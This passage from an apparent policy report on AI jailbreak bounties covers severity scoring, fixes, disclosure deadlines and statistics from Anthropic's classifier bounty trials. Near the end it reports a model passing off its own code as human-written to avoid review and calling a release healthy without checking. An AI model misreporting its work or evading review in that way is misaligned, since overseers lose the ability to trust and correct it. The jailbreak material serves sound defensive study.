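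A moving baseline can also hide gradual change. Suppose each new generation of models has a jailbreak that lets attackers do 10% more than before. Each jailbreak would get a low score, but after eight generations attackers could do more than twice as much as at the start. A company could watch for this by also scoring each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

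A jailbreak's rating could also drop while the report waits in the queue if another developer releases a strong model in the meantime. The company should score each report against the tools available on the day it arrived, and list the ones it used for comparison. Otherwise, researchers will lose money because of the company's delays.

### Who does the rating

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI companies have an incentive to play down the severity of jailbreaks and to dispute it with the outsiders who report them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that if AI companies own and maintain the method for scoring their own flaws, other people will doubt the results, as they would doubt the scores that some software makers give their own vulnerabilities.

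Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level does little to protect against this. The company still assigns the four scores that determine the provisional level, and a zero for capability gain is enough to determine it alone. A company also has the most room to choose its evidence for that score, since its staff decide which other models to test, how much help to give them and how many successes count as a match. The dispute in the Fable 5 case was over this judgment.

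Outsiders have biases too. A bounty hunter wants a high rating because it may bring more money, and a competitor may welcome an embarrassing result. Officials who fear being blamed for a cyberattack may prefer to overreact. So letting whoever found the flaw rate it probably won't solve the problem.

A company could reduce the problem by giving the researcher its score on every axis, with its reasons and comparison test results, and by letting an outside specialist settle disagreements about capability gain. The non-disclosure agreement would have to allow the specialist to see the jailbreak. The problem is smaller for software flaws, because anyone with the details of a vulnerability can calculate its CVSS score and compare it with the official one.

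Resilient Cyber would prefer an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, to take over the work on jailbreak scores. Its writer is a founding member of OWASP's own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), so the recommendation isn't neutral. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also from government agencies and a bank, so the membership is wider than that of a group of AI developers. Whether the Forum's scale becomes the standard instead will depend partly on who adopts it.

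### Flaws outside the scales

Both capability-based scales cover only cyber misuse. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a way to measure attempts to get around models' cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's scale has "cyber" in its name. Neither scale has a level for biology jailbreaks, which earn the largest published rewards. JEF covers biological and chemical subjects, but it doesn't compare the model's answers with what people can already find.

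The four axes would need changes to work for biology. With a software vulnerability, staff can give the same task to several other models and check whether the flaw is real. Nobody can safely check a pathogen recipe by following it, so experts would have to estimate the capability gain. Ease of weaponization would also have to include laboratory skill and access to materials, which may limit an attacker far more than prompting does. A biology scale would be less precise, but it could still distinguish textbook answers from those only a specialist could supply.

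The scales also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems. The second could do immediate damage. Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly advises judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorized access or automated actions, not by the technique alone.

Software companies have already had this problem with CVSS. Organizations used the basic score to decide what to fix first, although it doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found prioritizing by this score no better than choosing flaws at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that accounts for such factors.

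An AI company can avoid repeating the mistake by giving each jailbreak one rating for the technique and a separate one for every product it affects. The same jailbreak might be rated low for the cooking assistant and high for an agent that can place orders and read email. For an agent hijack, which has an identifiable victim, the company can set the product rating using its existing rules for software flaws.

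## Fixing flaws and telling other developers

A software company fixes the invoice flaw by adding the missing check, but most of the available repairs for a jailbreak or a prompt injection only make the attack harder. The same attack may also work on other companies' models, which stay exposed unless somebody tells those companies.

### What a fix can mean for a model

The table compares the main options with a software patch. The times are rough estimates.

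| Fix | Speed | Completeness | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch, for comparison | Days to months, and then users have to install it | Usually complete for that flaw | Sometimes breaks a feature or adds a new flaw |
| Change to the product around the model | Hours to weeks | Can fully block one harmful action, though attackers can still fool the model | The product does less, or asks the user to confirm more often |
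| New or retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Partial, since variants may get through | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Further training of the model | Weeks, or until the next model | Partial, but can weaken a whole family of attacks | The model may become overcautious or worse at other tasks |
| Account monitoring | Hours, once staff know what to look for | Weak, since the attacker may already have the answer | Suspensions of innocent users, including researchers |
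| Withdrawal | Hours | Complete for a model on the developer's own servers | Everybody loses the model |

Changes outside the model most resemble software patches. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic about a flaw that a few contractors had used to get an access key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block biology requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route had been open for several weeks, but that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

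A company can't close off a jailbreak that way, because the attacker uses the same chat box as everyone else. A classifier is often the quickest remedy, but it affects people with harmless requests, as Fable 5's new classifier did. The company can soften the effect by sending blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that requests flagged by Fable 5's cyber and biology safeguards visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. For requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic at first made Fable 5 less helpful without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologized and made those safeguards visible too. Hidden safeguards also make a fix harder to evaluate, because users can't report mistaken blocks they don't know about.

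Further training can remove some of the weakness itself, as it did when OpenAI trained its models against GPT-Red's attacks. But training a model to refuse more can make it less useful. In a note on a jailbreak found by the researcher Dave Kuszmar, Cullen quotes OpenAI as saying it wants more robust models "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance". SecurityWeek reported in early 2025 that OpenAI had patched many ChatGPT jailbreaks but researchers kept finding new ones.

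People disagree about how long jailbreaks take to fix. Google has said that fixing them requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as one reason it doesn't run a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a classifier can block a known class quickly while the tendency behind it stays in the model for years. If so, the slow repair explains why Google can't promise a complete fix, but not why it has no proper channel for reports.

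Software patches can also be slow. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%, though some of the reports may have been very recent. A patch also doesn't protect users until it reaches them. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, describes an early delay called the "upstream patch gap", when the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build on it haven't shipped it.

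A developer that runs a model on its own servers mostly avoids this gap, because one change reaches everyone who uses that version. If anyone can download the model, the gap may never close, because the developer can release a safer version but can't make people delete the old one.

### Testing a fix against variants

If the maker of the cooking assistant blocks only the exact wording of the pancake jailbreak, a slightly different prompt may still work. The company therefore has to test the fix with prompts that the people making it haven't seen.

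It could do this as follows:

1. Before changing anything, staff write several hundred variants of the prompt and keep 200 that work on the unrepaired assistant. A variant that never worked can't show that the fix did anything.
2. They give 100 of these to the team making the repair and keep the other 100 hidden.
3. After the repair, they run each hidden variant several times. If 30 of them still work, the team has mostly blocked the examples it was given.
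4. They also run 10,000 harmless requests, including difficult ones such as how to roast sweet potatoes. If wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 80, the fix would wrongly block another 3,000 requests a day for a service that gets a million harmless requests.
5. They rerun jailbreaks from earlier reports, because retraining can bring back an old weakness.
6. They invite the person who found the flaw to attack the repaired version, and offer a reward for any variant that works.

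Inviting the finder matters because the same few employees write the hidden variants, which may all resemble one another. Even if none of the 100 works, about 3% of similar variants could still work, and the test can't measure how well the fix would hold against someone who thinks differently. Anthropic's success rate for its new Fable 5 classifier is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how much the test cases differed from the original.

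### One jailbreak, several companies

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed software flaw reports to the affected companies since 1988. In April 2025, it warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* that each jailbreak could get dangerous or illicit content out of several AI services. CERT/CC acted as coordinator and published a statement from one of the developers, DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protections.

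Jailbreaks probably carry over between models because the models resemble each other. Developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to be helpful and what to refuse. Some products also run on the same underlying model, and attackers can try the same known methods on every model. FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it tested by combining simple techniques that were already public.

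If a researcher reports a jailbreak that works on several developers' models to only one of them, only that developer is likely to fix it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in their FLARE-AI study and found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Anthropic's security bounty rules allow it, but don't require it, to share the details of a report with third parties when that helps to fix the flaw. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it.

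A researcher can contact each company separately, but this takes time and doesn't always work. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for safety reports. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product feedback tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

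They suggest that companies may leave such reports unanswered partly because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence later. But one unanswered email doesn't show that SpaceXAI stayed silent for this reason, since a short-staffed safety team could also have failed to reply.

### FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad safe harbors for researchers, and coordination among the organizations that receive reports. FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool whose code is public, puts the standard reports and the coordination into practice, but safe harbors still depend on the companies.

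The survey of 12 reporting systems shows why a standard is needed. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, had 53. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the flaw was already public, which the people who handle reports consider critical for deciding what to do first. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

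FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even holding or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

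A finished FLARE-AI report records the affected system and version, what happened, how to reproduce it, who could be harmed and how badly, and whether the finder plans to publish. Only six of the up to 30 fields are required. The finder can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

Longpre and colleagues developed the tool with advice from 49 people at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws the researchers had already found. The researchers found some terms unclear, had no "unknown" option, and had nowhere to explain the files they uploaded, so the team made changes.

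These tests improved the form, but they didn't measure whether more people report flaws or whether companies fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to later research. The tool's list of channels will also need regular updates, since one of the 12 systems in the survey, Anthropic's disclosure program, has already closed.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't judge them, and it can't make anyone respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do more. They first ask each developer to do four things it could do now: narrow its non-disclosure agreements, publish a severity rubric, keep reporting channels open all year for every kind of dangerous jailbreak, and regularly share jailbreak data. If a developer grades the reports it receives, an independent expert should hear appeals. The company could overrule the expert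 only with its leaders' approval, and it would publish how often it did so.

The clearinghouse would check researchers' identities, grade their reports against one rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the flaws and could share data for training classifiers. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a reward from a fund the developers paid into. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's developer took to fix its jailbreaks, which outsiders currently can't find out.

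The main argument against the plan is that every additional recipient could leak the jailbreak. Project Zero, which searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication. It says such sharing had led to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include (Google Project Zero, 2019). A leaked biology jailbreak could do far more harm than most leaked software flaws.

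A clearinghouse could limit this risk by testing each jailbreak on every developer's model and sending the prompt only to the developers whose models are vulnerable. It would still hold a collection of the most dangerous known jailbreaks, so it would need very good security. That drawback seems acceptable for jailbreaks that affect several companies. If a jailbreak works on only one model, the researcher could report it directly to that model's developer.

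### Why researchers set publication deadlines

A publication deadline is the date when a researcher will make a flaw public, whether or not the company has fixed it. Project Zero adopted deadlines after Google's researchers had let companies choose the date for more than ten years. In that time, companies took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed some others.

Deadlines seem to have helped. By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and it had to publish only 95 of them (4.5%) without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. Project Zero reported these results itself, and companies may move faster for Google than for an unknown researcher. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

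Deadlines can also help users directly. Google (2010) argued for a 60-day limit on critical flaws because users are eventually better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected service.

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero answered that its reports usually covered only one part of a working attack, and that anybody skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. This answer assumes that attacks are hard to build, but they are getting easier.

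### From 90 days to 30

In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. The table shows the change, using the old figures from *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

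| Anthropic's time limits | Reports before January 1, 2027 | Reports from that date |
|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for a first reply before contacting an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

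Anthropic may extend its disclosure deadline by 14 days if the software's maintainers are making progress. Google's Project Zero is shortening its deadline more slowly but will end up stricter. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero's limit stays at 90 days for now, drops to 60 on February 2, 2027, and reaches 30 on January 3, 2028. Project Zero has also ended its grace period and the extra month it gave users to install a patch.

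Both teams argue that secrecy protects users less than it did, because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each month of independently finding a flaw that a researcher has reported. Over three months the chance is about 6%, so waiting for a careful patch adds little risk. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over three months is about 49%, and a patch released within one month would keep it to 20%.

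Those percentages are invented, but there is some evidence of the trend. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase must come from the growth in reports overall, and the people sending duplicates aren't attackers. Still, the increase suggests that different people with similar tools often find the same flaws.

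Project Zero adds that attackers can now use a patch to build a working attack almost immediately, so hiding the details for another month achieves little. It also now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate each date with the vendor.

The two teams disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives maintainers more time to fix less serious flaws, while Project Zero argues that severity has no effect on how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Project Zero is right about the likelihood, but a maintainer with 20 open reports still has to fix the worst flaws first, and Anthropic's two deadlines make that easier.

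It is less certain whether maintainers can keep up. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that they will eventually "burn out and give up". Project Zero is phasing in the shorter limits because vendors told it that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws. Anthropic tries to include a patch with each report and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many at once. Few of its reports are known to have led to patches so far, so a 30-day limit could mean publishing many unfixed flaws in software that volunteers maintain.

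### Deadlines for flaws with no complete fix

Software researchers already extend disclosure deadlines for flaws that are very hard to fix. Google gave 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic will negotiate a date when a repair requires changing an internet standard. A universal jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so extending the deadline until one exists could mean waiting forever.

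An ordinary deadline can still work for a prompt injection that hijacks an agent. The company can block the harmful action in the surrounding software within 30 days, even if the model remains easy to fool. If it doesn't, customers who learn about the flaw can disconnect the agent from their email or stop using it.

That argument fails for a biology jailbreak. The people at risk from a pathogen can't protect themselves by learning which prompt produced the instructions, so publishing the prompt would mainly help attackers. But the argument about rediscovery still applies, since somebody else may find the same jailbreak while the company delays. So a deadline is still useful if it forces the company to act and explain what it did, without releasing the method.

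Project Zero's new policy is a partial model for disclosing AI flaws. The team will no longer decide whether a flaw counts as fixed before it publishes, partly because vendors are trying remedies other than patches, such as temporarily switching off part of a program. An AI company could similarly agree that on day 30 the researcher may publish a short statement naming the model, the remedy, and how often hidden variants of the attack succeeded before and after it. A fall from 90% to 4% would show that the remedy had worked well, and a company that had to report a fall from 90% to only 85% would be embarrassed into doing more. If a jailbreak worked on several developers' models, they would all get the same date, so that the slowest couldn't hold up the others.

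The current biology bounties don't allow this. Anthropic will soon give other people 30 days to fix serious flaws in their software, but it hasn't set a date after which its own biology testers may say that a jailbreak existed.

When a vendor declines to fix a software flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that the vendor doesn't consider it a security problem. Copying this rule for AI would be dangerous. Several AI companies exclude all jailbreaks from their security programs, but a company's rejection of a report doesn't make a biology jailbreak any safer to publish. A researcher whose report is rejected should ask a government agency or a coordinator such as CERT/CC how it would handle the dangerous parts, then take the report there.

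## Judging what a program's results prove

A company learns little from a bounty in which nobody finds a flaw unless it knows how hard people looked and what would have counted as one. Few AI companies publish either. Anthropic has published both for most tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, so these tests are the best-documented bounty trials on an AI system.

### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

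Constitutional Classifiers are safety classifiers that Anthropic trains on conversations written by a language model. The model works from a list of allowed and forbidden topics, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 trial, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest system. Nearly all the researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was evaluating its own defenses.

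| Trial | Testers | Effort | What a universal jailbreak had to do | Refusal cost | Universal jailbreaks found | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, private | 183 active, of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | Get detailed answers to 10 questions | About 44% of ordinary traffic | None | $95,000 paid |
| February 2025, public | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Get detailed answers to 8 questions | Probably 0.38 percentage points more refusals | One | $55,000 paid |
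| May 2025, private | Invited researchers | Not announced | Work consistently across many topics | Not announced | Not announced | Up to $25,000 per jailbreak |
| Successor system, published January 2026, private | Not stated | About 1,736 hours | Get detailed answers to 8 questions | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | None | Up to $35,000 per jailbreak |

In the 2024 trial, an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A language model scored the answers. Participants could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Of the 113 reports, nine passed on more than six questions and none passed on all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail instead of half, no report passed on more than five questions.

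Anthropic estimated the hours from usage logs and then adjusted the estimate using a survey of participants, which gave a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

The 44% refusal rate matters more for interpreting the result, because nobody would pay for an assistant that refused almost half of its ordinary traffic. The trial showed that very strict classifiers could resist these testers, but it didn't show that usable ones could. Anthropic then built a less strict version and tested it with automated attacks, but the bounty participants never attacked it.

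One report in 2024 seemed to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a setup mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. A company that uses a bounty to decide whether to release a model should count such a report as a successful attack.

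The public demonstration probably used the lighter version, since both dealt with chemical weapons. It ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with no prize until February 5, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one jailbreak universal, another borderline and the other two not universal, and it paid all four participants.

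The demonstration is more informative than the 2024 trial because some participants broke the system. It took roughly 3,700 hours of effort per success if only the universal jailbreak counts, or 925 hours if all four successes count. The judges' decisions about the other three submissions therefore change the rate by a factor of four.

Anthropic (2025) announced that the May 2025 program would test an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but gave no results when the program ended. Cunningham and colleagues may have reported some later. They describe a bounty test of an older classifier system on the same model, in which testers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours' work each. They don't name the program, so linking their results to the May 2025 program is a guess.

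### Is the successor system better?

Cunningham and colleagues compare systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that make a system answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on its successor.

Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the successor at less than a third of the older system's rate, but a single discovery is little evidence. If the successor were as weak as the older system, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as an intermediate design, in which testers found two in 226,000 attempts, that chance would be about 48%. So the successor is probably better than the older system, but these numbers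 don't show that it resists attack better than the intermediate design. Its clearer advantage over that design is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing.

Anthropic also changed the test for the successor. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and gave testers practice questions with their scoring rubrics. These changes mostly helped the testers, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

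A bounty can fail to find a universal jailbreak in a system that skilled people can break. According to a footnote, bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on another version of the classifiers without finding one. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The 1,000 hours before Fable 5

The short summary of Fable 5's pre-launch bounty is that testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, supports a more qualified version of that claim.

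Anthropic ran a public and a private competition with Gray Swan, both on cyberattack tasks. In the public competition, testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. By June 5, 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took "on the order of 1,000 hours". That averages 36 seconds per attempt, close to the pace in the earlier trials, so the estimate is plausible. But it could easily be off by a few hundred hours in either direction, and saying "over 1,000" overstates Anthropic's estimate.

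Testers in the public competition found no universal jailbreak. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task, and both tasks were simpler ones that defenders also perform.

The private competition did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of submissions. Because the challenge was so hard, Anthropic decided to continue the private testing as hourly paid work to keep testers engaged, rather than rely on a prize alone.

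Anthropic lists further limits. Participants had to work through Gray Swan's site, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation once the classifier had blocked them, although real attackers could.

Testers outside the bounty got further. Within a few hours, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer attack, but they couldn't reliably get a whole attack completed, and they were still testing at launch. Another group, the firm Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version, and got Opus 4.8, running with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

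When the government forced the model off the market that June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that governments, private organizations and the company's own staff had tested the model for "thousands of hours in total", again without finding a universal jailbreak. Some of these testers were much stronger, but Anthropic didn't break down the hours by group, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the total. The company also wrote that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

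### What finding nothing in 1,000 hours rules out

When something never happens in n tries, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With no universal jailbreaks found in 1,000 hours of work, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours.

The 3 comes from the rate at which testers would have a 5% chance of finding nothing. If p is the chance of a find in any one hour, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours is (1 − p)^1000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

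The bound of one find per 333 hours is the worst case consistent with the evidence, not a best guess. At that rate, ten people working 40-hour weeks, or 400 hours in total, would have about a 70% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in the first week.

The February 2025 demonstration also shows how little a clean result can mean. Testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5's safeguards had been no stronger, 1,000 hours of testing would still have found none about 76% of the time.

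Even the one-in-333 figure depends on four assumptions:

- **Testers bring constant effort and skill.** They didn't in the demonstration, where all the successes came on the last two days. Had Anthropic stopped after the fifth day, it would have reported no finds and calculated a reassuring bound.
- **The hours are independent of one another.** In practice a tester builds on her earlier work, and many testers start from the same public methods. One universal jailbreak in the successor research took 100 hours to develop. A hundred people who try for ten hours each add up to 1,000 hours, but none of them works long enough to find a jailbreak like that.
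- **The system stays the same.** Anthropic added a cyber classifier to Fable 5 after the Amazon report. Anthropic has also rewritten the rules behind the model's biology classifier to make more room for harmless uses. Each change can close some gaps and open others, so hours spent on the old version count for less.
- **Testers resemble attackers.** A criminal can automate attempts, pool methods with others and keep going for months. On the other hand, Anthropic can ban an attacker's account, and nobody tells the attacker whether a dangerous answer is correct, whereas participants in the demonstration got an automatic grade.

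Counting people instead of hours avoids part of the independence problem. None of the 183 active testers in 2024 found a universal jailbreak, so by the same rule, up to 1.6% of similar people (16 in 1,000) might succeed given a similar amount of time.

By the same rule, a company would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a find to support a stronger claim, such as a bound of one find per 10,000 hours. At $50 an hour, that testing would cost about $1.5 million, and the testers would have to be skilled enough for the lack of finds to count as evidence.

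### Why a narrow flaw doesn't contradict the claim

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the Amazon jailbreak led to the model's suspension. Anthropic's claim about its pre-launch testing covered only universal jailbreaks, so the suspension doesn't show that the testing failed or that Anthropic misreported it. If 1,000 hours of testing had found no single wording that gets every dessert recipe out of the cooking assistant, a later jailbreak that worked only for pancakes would not contradict that finding.

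The system card had already recorded two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours of testing, or one per 500 hours. A popular model attracts far more attention than a contest. If people around the world spent 5,000 hours attacking Fable 5 in its first few days, that rate would predict about ten narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it still knew of no universal one and considered the jailbreaks reported so far minor.

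0DIN announced that it already had 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the Amazon one made headlines. 0DIN uses such finds to sell its services, and its scoring ignores capability gain, so the number doesn't show how much any of the 11 would have helped an attacker. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, a researcher also claimed a jailbreak, and Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

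A claim that no one found a universal jailbreak can be true and still omit partial successes. Willison was disappointed that the 2024 trial set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have shown worrying gaps. He's right that the headline result omits these gaps, although Sharma and colleagues do publish the partial results. More than 30 reports got past the safeguards on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so an attacker who needed just the easiest answer would have faced a much weaker defense than "no universal jailbreak" suggests.

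A company could also abuse the distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks by calling every later find narrow. It can avoid that suspicion by stating before launch what counts as universal, for example any method that completes 15 of 20 listed tasks. Anyone can then check a new jailbreak against the same list.

### What few reports can mean

Most programs publish much less than Anthropic did for these trials, and often outsiders can see only that a program has paid few rewards. As with OpenAI's safety bounty, the low number could be due to strong safeguards, low pay, a narrow scope or little publicity.

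Two hypothetical programs both announce that nobody found a jailbreak. In the first, 200 people spent 3,000 hours, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. In the second, 12 people spent 50 hours, so the bound is one per 17 hours, and the company has learned almost nothing.

A few more figures would help outsiders tell the explanations apart. This is the pattern one would expect from each:

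| Main reason for few valid reports | Active testers | Hours and attempts | Rejected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | Many | Many, from people who keep trying | Many near misses |
| Low pay | Few, although many people know of the program | Few per person | Few |
| Narrow scope | Many at first, then fewer | Falling as people learn the rules | Many real flaws that the rules exclude |
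| Little publicity | Few | Possibly many per person | Few |

Low pay and little publicity have similar effects on these figures. The company can tell them apart by changing one at a time. If it doubles the reward without advertising more widely and existing testers put in many more hours, low pay was a large part of the problem.

The time a company takes to fix flaws also helps explain why a program paid few rewards. While a flaw stays open, later testers may find it again and have their reports rejected as duplicates. Two rewards and 60 duplicates therefore indicate slow repairs rather than a strong product.

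A company can also test the bounty itself. It could secretly give some participants a version with a weakness that its own staff have already found, and measure how long the participants take to find it. If 50 good testers miss the planted weakness for a month, their failure to find anything else is little evidence that the system is safe. This test would be safest with harmless stand-in questions, and the company should pay for the planted weakness as if it were real.

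### The figures a program should publish

None of these figures reveals a jailbreak, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them:

1. The number of active testers, with a definition of "active". Sharma and colleagues counted people who had sent at least 15 queries and whom the classifiers had blocked at least three times. In the February demonstration, the number of participants equals the number who passed the first question, so Anthropic may have left out people who tried and failed at the start.
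2. Hours of testing, with a range and the method behind the estimate. It would also help to say how many people spent more than, say, 50 hours, since some jailbreaks take that long.
3. The number of attempts, and whether testers could automate them.
4. Reports received, accepted and rejected, with the reason for each rejection. A company should list duplicates, out-of-scope reports and failed reproductions separately.
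5. Partial successes. "No report answered all ten questions" is much more useful alongside the number that answered seven, eight or nine.
6. Grading errors. In the February demonstration, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run.
7. The exact system under test, its refusal rate on ordinary traffic, and the date of every change.
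8. The median time to a first remedy and to a full repair, plus the number of accepted flaws still open.
9. What testers outside the bounty found in the same system.

Anthropic's two research papers cover most of this list, but not how long fixes took. Anthropic would have to loosen the non-disclosure agreement for its current biology program before participants could discuss such figures. An independent auditor with access to the reports could confirm the counts without revealing the prompts.

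### Risks that a bounty barely tests

All the trials above measured how well safeguards stop an outsider from getting forbidden help. A bounty on Fable 5 provides little evidence about the risks of giving trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, because a partner's employee could misuse it without needing a jailbreak.

The largest gap in what a bounty covers is how a model behaves inside the company before release. Staff may give a new model access to private code and long, unsupervised tasks weeks before any bounty hunter sees it. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another in which it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. An outside tester typing into a contest page could not have seen either.

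Anthropic looks for such behavior by other means. It collects reports from staff who try the model early and automatically monitors records of the model's work. It also examines the model's internal activity for signs that the model recognizes a test, and checks whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. Most of these methods need access that a company wouldn't give to hundreds of bounty hunters.

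A company could borrow from bounties by paying its own employees for well-documented reports of a model misbehaving at work. Employees have access to the model and see it earliest. But they also have a stake in the launch date, so the reports should go to someone with no stake in it.

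## Whether bug bounties can become an industry standard

Employees, bounty hunters and ordinary users all find flaws in AI models, but few rules oblige a developer to read their reports, let alone pay for them. People who want bounties to become "standard" may mean any of three changes:

- Most AI companies run a bounty because customers and researchers expect it. Bounties would then be a common practice.
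- AI companies agree on a technical specification, a document that defines terms and steps so that any two companies following it do roughly the same thing.
- A government makes bounties a legal duty and can penalize companies that don't run one.

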